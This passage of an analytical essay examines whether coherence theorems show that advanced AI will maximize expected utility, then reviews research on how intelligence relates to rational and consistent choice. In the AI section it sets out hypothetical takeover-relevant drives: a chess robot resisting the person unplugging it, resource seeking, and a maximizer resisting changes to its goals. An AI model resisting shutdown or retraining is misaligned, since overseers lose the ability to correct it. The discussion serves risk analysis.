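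Someone who foresaw the second move could decline the first, so this pump works only on people who don't plan ahead. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for people who do. Yudkowsky warns that his examples are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" than proofs. He says the real argument for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, it shows that any rule for acting on evidence either matches the choices of someone who updates probabilities in the standard way or does worse than a rule that matches them. But the theorem assumes a numerical measure of loss, so it cannot show that an agent must have one.

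### Does every inconsistency cost something?

The philosopher Adam Bales has set out what the pessimists' argument would need in order to work:

1. An agent that breaks any of the axioms is exploitable, meaning that someone could offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable.
3. Knowing that an AI maximizes expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

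Bales rejects all three, although he thinks that something weaker survives in each case.

He objects to the claim about exploitation because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Imagine an AI that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay as much to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of this as to remove a 10% chance. The AI has not suffered a guaranteed loss, though its choices may seem extreme, because each payment reduces a risk it cares about. If a swindler promised it infinite value in return for £100, it would still have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether some other use of the £100 offered a better chance of infinite value.

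Pessimists could drop continuity and use a theory that needs fewer axioms. Such theories exist, but they restrict an agent's behavior less, so they may be less useful for predicting what it will do. Pessimists could also keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as they remember that it is one. Bales takes both options seriously.

Completeness is more controversial. Suppose a student has no preference between a career in medicine and one in music. If she were indifferent, an extra dollar for going into medicine would settle it. But she may find the two so hard to compare that the dollar makes no difference. She then prefers medicine with the dollar to medicine without it, but has no preference between either of them and music. No utility scale can represent this, because music would have to be exactly as good as two things that are not equally good.

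A dealer could exploit the student if she judged each swap on its own. She would be willing to swap medicine with the dollar for music, and then music for medicine without the dollar, which would leave her a dollar worse off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent like this can protect itself by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the student would accept music and then refuse the second swap, avoiding the sure loss while her preferences stay incomplete.

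The rule would help even the adviser with circular preferences. He would pay $1 to exchange his bonds for cash, but would then refuse the fund because he prefers the bonds he gave up. He would lose $1 instead of $3 and end up with cash, which he prefers to the bonds.

Thornley concludes that AI safety researchers have spent years citing theorems that do not exist. They needed a theorem showing that any agent we cannot represent as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow dominated strategies. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Yudkowsky meant something looser, that if an agent isn't harming itself in some particular way, we can see it as having some corresponding kind of consistency. This fairly describes what Yudkowsky wrote, but on the looser version we have to check whether each kind of inconsistency harms the agent, and the student's inconsistency seems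 harmless.

Omohundro had tried to answer the point about completeness years earlier, in a talk he posted alongside the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that a system might face a choice between any two outcomes, and would then have to choose. But the student could choose by tossing a coin, and we would learn nothing about which career she preferred. Bales is more sympathetic to the axiom than Thornley is, because by "preference" he means only how an agent is disposed to choose. He wants to model what an AI does, whereas Thornley asks whether it will really decide by maximizing expected utility. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his own purpose.

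### Would an advanced AI bother to be consistent?

Yudkowsky makes his more careful case in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a 2015 Arbital article. Suppose an AI pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up where it began. Its programmers don't want it to waste $150, so they will try to fix it. A training process that rewards good results will tend to favor versions that stay put. The AI may also notice the waste and change itself. None of this requires anyone, including the AI, to care about rationality for its own sake. Competition adds to the pressure, since rivals have an incentive to find an agent's weaknesses and take its money.

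Bales accepts that these pressures exist but doubts that they go all the way. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member is consistent. Suppose three directors rank three plans like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
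| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X. In principle, someone could run a money pump on this board by repeatedly charging it to swap one option for another it prefers. Companies still use board votes, presumably because this rarely happens or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk.

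An AI might likewise gain little from perfect consistency. To exploit its inconsistent preferences, someone would have to know what they were and have the right goods to offer. Most people who take advantage of others instead lie, use force or trade on better knowledge of the stock market, and none of the axioms protects an agent against that. Madoff, for example, defrauded his investors by lying to them, which would have worked even if their preferences were consistent.

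Making an AI's preferences more consistent takes effort and computing power that could have gone into making it better at spotting fraud. Bales also mentions evidence that more intelligent animals may be less consistent in some of their choices.

The most interesting drawback he describes concerns an AI that corrects itself. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing its successor. To make the successor's preferences consistent, it has to reverse at least one of its own. If it makes the successor prefer A to C, the successor might pay to exchange C for A, which the present AI considers a change for the worse. The present AI therefore has a reason to fix the circular preferences, since they can lose it money through repeated trades, but it also has a reason to reject any particular fix.

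This does not show that the AI would keep its circular preferences. If they were costing it a fortune, it might accept an imperfect fix, though perhaps not to save a few dollars.

Yudkowsky makes concessions that his critics sometimes overlook. He says that perfect coherence takes more resources than any real agent has, and mainly defends the claim that *humans* will not be able to predict any large inconsistency in a highly optimized AI. He argues that if we can spot a damaging mistake in advance, the AI will have the resources to spot it too. He allows for inconsistencies so harmless that nobody bothers to remove them, and for unusual designs that escape the argument. He also allows that developers might make a system powerful by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power and then somehow prevent it from improving itself. In a related article, he gave a 75% probability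 that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimization.

Bales's own weaker conclusion is close to this. He thinks the pressures will probably make advanced AI more like an expected-utility maximizer than it would otherwise have been, especially in situations it meets often or where someone is likely to exploit it. He says it is hard to tell how much more.

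### What could we predict about a maximizer?

Bales thinks that even if we knew a future AI would maximize expected utility perfectly, that alone would not let us predict anything it would do. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had made a similar objection in 2018, in the post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

Any behavior can be described as maximizing expected utility if you choose the utility function after watching the behavior. For example, a wind-up toy that marches into a wall and keeps marching perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it takes exactly those steps and 0 to every other history. The same method works for a person, a rock or a chess program that plays at random, so describing a system as an expected utility maximizer does not distinguish a dangerous planner from a toy.

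The trick also works on the money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. These trades could make sense if the agent values a banana at one o'clock more than an apple at one o'clock, and a carrot at two more than a banana at two. Each payment would then have bought something the agent preferred. Similarly, the adviser with the bonds could say that he enjoys variety.

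So the pessimists need to restrict what counts as an outcome. If an outcome can include the time, the route and the feel of the trade, no behavior breaks the axioms and nobody is ever exploited. If outcomes are just quantities of fruit or money, Alice wasted 3 apples. Yudkowsky's examples restrict outcomes by assuming that the agent wants more of some resource. That assumption makes his conclusions nontrivial, but it does not come from the theorem.

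Katja Grace's reply to Shah, also on the Alignment Forum page, is *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The title claims less than the view Shah attacked, since a force can be real without being strong enough to prevail. The taxi example illustrates one such force. An AI that already cares about $150 has a reason to stop wasting it, even if we could invent a strange utility function to excuse the rides. The wind-up toy is under no such pressure because it cares about nothing.

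Bales thinks we can make the theory informative by finding independent evidence about an AI's goals. We might study today's systems, or argue that simple goals are more likely than complicated ones. If a chess program's goal is to win as many games as possible, with no limit on where or when, it would probably seek resources and try to survive. If its goal is to win the current game, it may have no reason to do either beyond the next hour. These predictions depend mainly on the goal, and once we know it, we may not need the theorem.

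### Danger without full coherence

Pessimists can therefore make a simpler argument. A system much more capable than people could do great harm if it pursued some aims reasonably well and those aims conflicted with ours, even if it lacked complete preferences or a single scale of value.

Human history offers some evidence that agents can do great harm without being strongly coherent. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that no human or other animal has the strong coherence that many AI risk scenarios assume, and that deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, seems unlikely to produce it. Yet people have dammed rivers and wiped out species while disagreeing with one another, changing their minds and violating the independence axiom.

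A weak tendency towards an aim is enough if there is plenty of time and mistakes are reversible. Suppose a system moves one step towards its aim 60% of the time and one step away from it 40% of the time. After 10,000 independent steps, it will on average be 2,000 steps closer, give or take about 100. But if a plan has 500 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed less than 1% of the time. Seizing power from a watchful opponent is probably more like the second case, unless the system can notice and repair its mistakes. The fallback therefore still depends on some consistency over time, and the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has proposed that more intelligent systems may have less of it.

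Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 restatement of the case already leans this way, since they allow for "inefficiencies" in a working mind, which could include a good deal of inconsistency. An earlier list of Yudkowsky's premises, which the economist Bryan Caplan answered point by point, begins with the orthogonality thesis and the claim that an AI could harm us without hating us, because it has other uses for our atoms. Neither premise requires the AI to be perfectly consistent. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

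The fallback keeps both of these premises and, at least as a tendency, Omohundro's point about resources. Omohundro (2013) writes in *Rational agents have universal drives* that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more usually allows better results. A system can act on this without being a perfect maximizer, as people do. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe the arguments for the drives as compelling but "primarily philosophical". A loosely consistent system may also seek only a modest amount of anything.

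The fallback leaves pessimists much less able to predict what an AI will do. Suppose the chess robot expects to win a million more games if it stays on, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping the person who has come to unplug it. If it ignores the threat, it has time to win ten more games, and if it resists and fails, it wins none. A robot that maximizes total wins will resist, because resisting wins 1,000 games on average. A robot that likes winning but is erratic about long shots may carry on playing. If the chance of success were 90%, many inconsistent agents would resist too. The fallback is therefore a better reason to worry about systems that could easily overpower us than to expect every advanced AI to fight for every small advantage.

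They also can no longer claim that advanced systems of every design will become the same kind of agent, so they can't be confident that an AI will guard its goals forever. A perfect maximizer of the wrong goal would almost always resist being given a different one. Developers might be able to retrain a system with several loosely held aims before it did much damage, but they would then have to worry about how firmly it held the new ones.

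## How far do intelligence and rationality come apart in people?

Omohundro expected self-improving machines to find and remove the inconsistencies that people live with. Psychologists have studied such inconsistencies since the 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to show that people judge probabilities with mental shortcuts that lead to predictable errors. Some people make these errors much more often than others, so researchers can check whether people who score well on intelligence tests make fewer.

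### How to test for rational thinking

A typical test of rationality is a short puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. Stanovich and West use one about an imaginary virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test for the virus detects everyone who has it but also comes back positive for 5% of people who don't. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus?

The most common answer is 95%, but the right one is about 2%. Out of 1,000 people, one has the virus and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive, so only one of the 51 people with a positive result is infected. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

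P(virus | positive) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02

Someone who answers 95% has overlooked how rare the virus is. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect and count it as a failure of epistemic rationality. Other puzzles test instrumental rationality. In one, people say whether they would sit through a dull film because they had already paid for the ticket. These puzzles don't test whether people's goals are sensible, so a high scorer could still have poor judgment about what to want.

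Intelligence helps with some of them. In *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, Stanovich and West (1998) studied how over 900 people used base rates and false-positive rates. (P(D/~H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is false, which is 5% in the virus puzzle.) People who saw that the false-positive rate mattered and adjusted their estimates properly scored higher on tests of cognitive ability.

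### Biases that intelligence hardly reduces

Ten years later, the same two psychologists published a long list of errors that seemed to have nothing to do with intelligence. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which cognitive ability did not correlate with many well-known biases, including:

- *Framing effects:* choosing differently when someone describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains.
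- *Anchoring:* letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it.
- *Sunk-cost effect:* sticking with a bad investment because of what it has already cost.
- *Outcome bias:* judging a decision by how it turned out, even if nobody could have known.
- *Omission bias:* treating harm from an action as worse than the same harm from doing nothing.
- *Myside bias:* weighing evidence in favor of one's existing opinions.

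The list also included base-rate neglect and the certainty effect. The certainty effect is the preference for a sure thing, and it underlies Allais's puzzle about the $1 million.

In a further experiment, more able participants did avoid some errors more often. One was denominator neglect, as when someone would rather draw from a bowl with 8 winning beans out of 100 than from a bowl with 1 out of 10, because 8 is more than 1. Another was probability matching, which is guessing each outcome as often as it occurs. Suppose you repeatedly guess the color of a card drawn from a pack that is 70% red, with the card put back and the pack reshuffled each time. If you guess red 70% of the time, you will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but if you always guess red, you will be right 70% of the time. More able participants were also more likely to avoid belief bias, which is accepting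 a bad argument because its conclusion is believable, and a common mistake on a card puzzle about testing rules.

The 1998 experiments linked base-rate neglect to ability, but the 2008 studies did not. How researchers set up the test explains much of the difference.

### When nobody sees the comparison

In a *between-subjects* design, each participant answers only one version of a question, and researchers look for the bias by comparing groups. For instance, Stanovich and West told one group that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Another group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. This difference was just as large among participants above the median in intelligence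 as among those below it.

National loyalty may not fully explain the difference, since some people may have been reluctant to tell another country what to ban. Whatever the cause, the difference was no smaller among more intelligent participants. Anyone who saw both versions would probably notice that similar cars deserve similar treatment, but each participant saw only one, so nothing prompted them to consider how they would have answered the other.

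Intelligence seems to help more in a *within-subjects* design, where the same person sees both sides of the comparison. One example is the conjunction fallacy. People read a description of a woman named Linda that makes her sound like a feminist activist. Most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stanovich and West (2008) listed this fallacy among the biases unrelated to ability. But Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, showed both statements together to 331 people, and the number of correct choices correlated at .39 with scores on a test of completing visual patterns. They also used seven problems of this kind and a fairly varied sample, both of which tend to raise a correlation, so the design may not explain all of the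 difference.

A warning can help in the same way. In studies of belief bias, researchers tell participants to assume that the premises are true, however odd they seem. They might then ask whether "cigarettes are good for the health" follows from the premises that everything people smoke is good for the health and that people smoke cigarettes. It does, and more intelligent people are better at setting aside what they know about smoking. But when researchers ask people to rate arguments about abortion without telling them to set their own opinions aside, more intelligent people are as biased as everyone else.

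Stanovich and West's explanation is that intelligence helps people override a tempting response only if they notice that there is something to override. This fits what the psychologist Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues found when they asked people to criticize flawed experiments. People with greater verbal ability reasoned better about all of the experiments. But they were harsher on the ones whose conclusions they disliked, by just as much as people with less verbal ability were.

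Stanovich coined the word *dysrationalia*, by analogy with dyslexia, for irrational thinking and behavior in people with adequate intelligence. Some intelligence researchers don't think the evidence for this idea is good enough yet. *Overemphasized "g"* calls the idea appealing but argues that its supporters must first meet the usual standards of intelligence research, for example by showing that their measures of bias are reliable and correlate well with one another.

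### How much of the gap comes from poor measurement?

Stanovich and West put the usual correlation between intelligence and performance on individual puzzles about probability and scientific reasoning at roughly .20 to .35. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is only 4% to 12%. But two problems make these figures too low.

One is *restriction of range*. If everyone in a sample is fairly intelligent, differences in intelligence can't explain much about how they behave. Much of this research used university students, who had already been selected partly for intelligence. A contributor to *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations*, an online discussion of Stanovich's work, points out that one important set of results came from students in the upper half of SAT takers, and suspects that the correlations would be much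 higher in the general population.

The other problem is *unreliability*. A reliable test gives the same person a similar score each time. A single puzzle is a poor test because someone may misread it, guess correctly or have seen it before. This noise pulls correlations towards zero. Using several items helps, but often not enough. The four rationality tests that Burgoyne and colleagues used had reliabilities of .44 to .69, where 1 means no noise, compared with .81 to .88 for their three tests of abstract reasoning. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* notes that other studies have had similar trouble, even with tasks that contain several items.

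Statisticians have formulas for estimating what a correlation r would be without these problems:

Corrected for unreliability: r / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Corrected for restricted range: r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here u is the spread of intelligence in the whole population divided by its spread in the sample. Suppose a study finds a correlation of .30, and the reliabilities are .50 for the rationality puzzle and .85 for the intelligence test. The first formula raises the correlation to .46. If the participants were exactly the upper half of a bell curve, u would be about 1.66, and the second formula would raise .46 to about .65. Together, the two corrections would raise the shared variation from 9% to about 42%.

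The figures are invented, and the formulas rely on assumptions, such as that the relationship is equally strong among people of low and high intelligence. But the example shows that two tests can have a correlation of .30 even when the abilities they measure are much more closely linked. Stanovich and West accept that such corrections are needed, but maintain that the correlations still leave room for large gaps between a person's intelligence and rationality. Even at .65, more than half of the variation in rationality would be unrelated to intelligence.

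Neither formula changes a correlation of exactly zero, so measurement problems can't easily explain away the results for the biases on the 2008 list, though they could still hide a weak link with intelligence. In a between-subjects study, each person answers only one version of the problem, so nobody has an individual bias score. Researchers have to compare the size of the bias in students of higher and lower ability instead. Both groups are fairly bright, so the study could miss a modest difference between people of low and high intelligence.

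Giving everyone both versions would solve this problem, but it can weaken the bias. In one study from *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, 157 people answered the gain versions of framing problems at the start of a session and the loss versions at the end. Of the eight biases tested, only framing and outcome bias had effects smaller than medium-sized. When few people show much of a bias, there is little variation for intelligence to explain.

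### What better measurement finds

Burgoyne and colleagues dealt with both problems better than most. They recruited participants from Georgia Tech and the wider Atlanta community, and about half had never been to college. Each person took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. The researchers then estimated *latent factors*, which represent what several tests have in common, without the noise specific to each test.

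The factors for rationality and general intelligence correlated at .54, so they shared 29% of their variation. When the researchers forced the two factors to be identical, their model fitted the data significantly worse. The rationality tests still correlated with one another after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, although this could be partly because the puzzles had a similar format.

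However, their rationality factor is narrow and mainly measures reasoning about probability. It explains 74% of the variation in scores on the Linda-type problems, but only 33% on a base-rate test and 11% on the card puzzle, which was so hard that the average score was 0.74 out of 10. The correct answers are also sometimes debatable. In one base-rate problem, participants judge whether a single man who works on Wall Street and wears Armani suits is more likely to live in a condo or a farmhouse, given that nearly everyone in his group lives in a farmhouse. Burgoyne and colleagues accept that a reasonable person could consider the two about equally likely.

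The fourth test used medical problems like the one about the virus, and people who did better on the other tests gave answers that were further from the correct ones. The researchers left this test out of the factor. They suspect that the wording confused people, since at least one problem didn't give a false-positive rate.

Another possibility is that people who think harder about such problems tend to settle on the same wrong method. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reports that the least reflective participants had an average error close to zero on base-rate problems, because their overestimates and underestimates canceled out. The most reflective participants made smaller errors overall, but these errors averaged 11.9 points in one direction. This can't fully explain the odd result, since Burgoyne's better reasoners made larger errors.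 But if a problem misleads careful reasoners, a shared method could lead all of them away from the official answer.

Studies that add up scores on many different tasks also find a closer link between intelligence and rationality than studies of single puzzles do, because the noise partly cancels out. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a set of decision-making tests whose total score correlated .61 with a pattern-completion test and .50 with reading comprehension. Stanovich and West calculated an earlier total score, which correlated .53 with SAT scores.

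The highest of these figures comes from Stanovich's own test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which he developed with West and Maggie Toplak to measure what IQ tests miss. The total score across its 20 subtests correlated at .695 with a short ability test of antonyms, vocabulary and analogies, which means the two tests share about 48% of their variation. The correlation was only about .50 for the subtests on probability and statistics.

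### Is rationality just intelligence?

The psychologist Timothy Bates thinks that the Cognitive Reflection Test, a well-known measure of rationality, is really an intelligence test. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes his analysis of data from 1,570 twins in Australia, who had taken this test along with tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern recognition. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

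Bates found that one general factor explained performance on both kinds of test, and that a separate factor for rationality did not improve the model. He also compared identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. Genes strongly influenced both sets of scores, and much of the overlap between them was genetic. Bates concluded that irrationality is "one of the best IQ tests available".

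His conclusion fits this particular test fairly well. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports a correlation of .62 between a seven-question version of the test and a 16-question intelligence test. Correcting only for the reflection test's reliability of .70 would raise this to about .74. In *What is the CRT?*, Welsh describes a growing consensus that the test mostly measures numerical and other cognitive abilities.

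But it may also measure something more. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test together. It compared eight questions of the bat-and-ball kind with eight equally difficult math questions that had no tempting wrong answer. The reflection questions were better at predicting other results. This suggests that resisting a tempting answer takes more than skill at math, though it doesn't refute Bates, whose ability tests covered more than math.

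Bates's study can't settle the broader question, because the reflection test was its only measure of rationality. The bat-and-ball problem includes every fact needed to solve it, and anyone who checks the obvious answer will find that it is wrong, but someone deciding whether to ban a foreign car has no similar way to spot a mistake. The study therefore reveals little about myside bias, framing or sunk costs, where Stanovich and West had found the strongest evidence that intelligence and rationality are separate.

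### How large is the dissociation?

The gap between intelligence and rationality depends mainly on the kind of test. The last column of the table below shows what each correlation would mean for people in the top half for intelligence, assuming both traits follow a bell curve.

| Measure of rationality | Correlation with intelligence | Shared variation | Chance of also being in the top half for rationality |
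|---|---|---|---|
| Many biases in between-subjects studies | About 0 | About 0% | 50% |
| Single puzzles about probability or science | .20 to .35 | 4% to 12% | 56% to 61% |
| Latent factor in Burgoyne and colleagues | .54 | 29% | 68% |
| Stanovich's comprehensive test | .695 | 48% | 74% |

Intelligence doesn't guarantee rational thinking. Large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. But when people know they are solving a problem and are given the relevant facts, the more intelligent ones are noticeably more likely to reason well, and this link looks stronger as the tests improve. Intelligence is almost unrelated to myside bias, and to framing, anchoring and outcome bias when each person sees only one version of the question.

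Rationality is also a less unified trait than intelligence. In Burgoyne's study, scores on the card puzzle correlated at .29 with scores on the Linda-type problems and at .19 with scores on the base-rate test, while the three tests of abstract reasoning correlated at .56 to .66 with one another. Someone who is good at avoiding one bias may therefore be only average at avoiding another, whatever their IQ. Researchers still disagree about whether there is one rationality factor or several.

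Psychologists have only partly explained the variation in rationality that differences in intelligence don't explain. Some of it comes from what people have learned, such as how to combine a base rate with a test result. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* treats intelligence and dispositions, such as a willingness to consider other views, as separate ingredients of rational thinking. This sounds plausible, but in one study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, a measure of such dispositions explained only 3% of the variation in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained.

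At least some of the leftover variation reflects real differences between people, though. Burgoyne and colleagues also cite research in which adults who scored poorly on decision-making tests tended to have more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers controlled for abstract reasoning.

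## Are more intelligent creatures more consistent in their choices?

The pessimistic inference is only that a capable agent's choices will fit one ranking of outcomes, whatever that ranking is. Supporting it requires different evidence from that provided by most rationality puzzles, which have an official right answer. Economists can test whether people's choices fit one ranking by looking at what they choose, without first deciding what they ought to want.

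### How to catch an inconsistent shopper

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on coffee and tea. The prices swap between the first week and the second, and she buys the following:

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's drinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | $10 | $8 |

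In week 1 she could have bought 2 coffees and 4 teas and had $2 left for more drinks, but she chose 4 coffees and 2 teas, so she apparently prefers that combination. In week 2 she could have bought 4 coffees and 2 teas, again with $2 left, but she chose 2 coffees and 4 teas. If she always prefers more drinks to fewer, no utility scale fits both weeks, because U(4, 2) would have to be both greater and smaller than U(2, 4).

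She broke the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. In economics, a person reveals a preference for A over B by buying A when B was affordable. A chain of such purchases also reveals it, such as buying A when C was affordable and C when B was affordable. GARP requires that someone who has revealed a preference for A over B never buys B when A would have cost less. The economist Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a list of purchases obeys GARP, some utility function could have produced all of them.

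Afriat also devised an index of how badly someone breaks the rule. It is based on how much all of a person's budgets must shrink, by the same percentage, for the contradictions to disappear. The shopper's budgets have to shrink from $10 to $8, where the other week's drinks are only just affordable, so her index is 0.80. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. Economists often interpret the shortfall from 1 as the share of the budget that a person wastes through inconsistency.

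A change in taste might explain the shopper's choices, since the second week may have been hot and she may have lost her taste for coffee. Experimenters deal with this by collecting all the choices in one sitting. They then carry out one choice at random, so that people have a reason to take each one seriously.

GARP is less demanding than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It tests for a complete and transitive ranking but not for independence, so someone could pass it and still make the inconsistent choices in Allais's puzzle. A high score is therefore only partial evidence that someone maximizes expected utility.

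### Adults with money at stake

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults from a panel representing the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions online, dividing points between two accounts. The exchange rate between the accounts changed with each decision, as prices would. At the end, the computer picked one decision and one account at random and paid €0.25 for each point in that account.

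The average index was 0.881, so people behaved as if they were wasting about 12% of their budgets. Less educated people scored 2.6 percentage points lower than more educated people, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones. The study's estimates for wealth imply that one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between people, was roughly 13 points. The education gap was therefore only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the age gap about two fifths.

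The study provides less evidence about intelligence itself. The panel had tried a short pattern-completion test, but nearly everyone got the same score. The remaining measure was the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem and which 467 of the participants had taken. Their scores correlated at .193 with the consistency index, so the two measures shared less than 4% of their variation. Both are probably noisy, but even if each had a reliability of only .50, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation to about .39, well below the .54 that Burgoyne and colleagues found between general intelligence and their rationality factor. Choi and colleagues mention one similar result from another team, a correlation of about .22 between IQ and avoiding contradictory answers in a list of choices about risk and delay.

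Consistency may not be a single trait. Of the participants, 624 had also taken part in a different experiment on risk, which estimated how often each person chose at random instead of following a preference. The correlation between that estimate and the consistency index was only .178. A person who is consistent in one kind of decision is only slightly more likely to be consistent in another, even when both involve gambling for money.

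The index seems to measure something that matters outside the experiment. Households had 15% to 19% more wealth when the person who managed their finances scored one standard deviation higher. The 2014 journal version by Choi and colleagues gives the same range. The estimates control for income and education, and they barely changed when the researchers also controlled for conscientiousness and attitudes to risk. This makes it less likely that the index only measures how carefully people use a mouse, though it doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer.

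However, a perfect score doesn't require good choices. Someone who always puts every point in the first account is perfectly consistent and so scores 1. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so this choice is a mistake whenever the first account is the more expensive one. About 2.5% of the participants allocated their points almost exactly this way. To detect such mistakes, the researchers added an imaginary mirror image of each decision, with the prices and the allocation swapped, and checked whether the whole set was still consistent. The average score dropped from 0.881 to 0.733.

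### Children choosing snacks

If consistency comes with general mental ability, it should improve as children grow up. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, tested this with bags of potato chips and boxes of juice. They gave 11 lists of combinations of these to 31 second graders (aged about 7), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates, who circled their favorite on each list. Everyone had two chances to change their minds and took home one of the combinations they had picked.

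Each 7-year-old made 11 choices, of which an average of 4.3 conflicted with another. The average was 2.1 for the 11-year-olds and 2.0 for the undergraduates, while choosing at random would have produced more than 8. Only 26% of the 7-year-olds made no inconsistent choices, compared with 62% of the 11-year-olds and 65% of the undergraduates. The 11-year-olds were therefore much more consistent than the 7-year-olds, but the undergraduates were only slightly more consistent than the 11-year-olds, even though they were ten years older and had been admitted to a university.

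The plateau may be partly due to an easy test, since older children seem to have more room for improvement when they choose among three foods instead of two. In *Are the smart kids more rational?*, Bruyneel, Cherchye and colleagues (2012) had 100 Belgian children, aged 5 to 12, choose between combinations of grapes, mandarins and letter-shaped biscuits. Over nine choices, 31% of the kindergartners were fully consistent, as were 48% of the third graders and 53% of the sixth graders. In a similar experiment with undergraduates, 92% were. Random choices would have been fully consistent only about 13% of the time.

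As children get older, they gain patience and experience in choosing snacks as well as intelligence, so a better test compares children of the same age. Harbaugh and colleagues had mathematics scores for 37 of their sixth graders. Those with higher scores were slightly more consistent, but the correlation was about .12, which could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

Bruyneel and colleagues asked teachers to rate each child against classmates in mathematics, language and creativity. The consistent and inconsistent children had nearly the same average mathematics rating, at 7.36 and 7.37 out of 10. A relationship appeared only when the researchers considered mathematics and language together. Among children with similar language ratings, those rated higher in mathematics were more consistent, but among children with similar mathematics ratings, those rated higher in language were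 less consistent.

Teachers' ratings of mathematics and language ability tend to go together, so their opposite effects can hide each other. The researchers conclude that the kind of intelligence matters. But the result comes from 92 children and relies on teachers' impressions. The effect of mathematics was significant only at the 10% level, which is a lenient standard. The researchers had no explanation for the negative effect of language, and it would be unwise to build a theory on it before someone replicates it.

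Pass rates also vary so much between tests that we can't compare groups who took different ones. Harbaugh and colleagues mention a study in which 57% of college students broke GARP when choosing among eight goods. In another, between 5% and 50% of women in a psychiatric hospital broke it when buying things from the hospital's shop, depending on how the researchers treated recording errors. These results don't show that the patients were more rational than the students.

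Harbaugh and colleagues had first tried using economics professors and graduate students as their adult comparison group. Most of them knew the theory and worried mainly about embarrassing themselves. They picked combinations at the extreme ends of the lists, which they knew would guarantee consistency, and thought less about which snacks they wanted. Their expertise made their choices more consistent but a worse guide to their preferences.

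### Do simpler animals find it easier?

Among people, then, ability and consistency have at most a modest positive relationship. Stanovich argued in 2013 that the relationship reverses when we compare people with other species. According to his abstract, as reproduced in the online discussion *Why humans are sometimes less rational than animals*, animals are largely rational by the standard of the axioms and humans often are not. He expects this because the axioms are easier for a simpler mind to follow. He gives three reasons.

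First, people respond to context. Suppose a guest can take a small slice of cake or a medium one. He takes the small slice because taking the biggest would look greedy. If the host then adds a large slice to the plate, he takes the medium one. He has now chosen small over medium and medium over small, although those two slices haven't changed. The economist Amartya Sen made examples like this well known. A hungry dog would take the biggest slice both times, so its choices would fit a single ranking.

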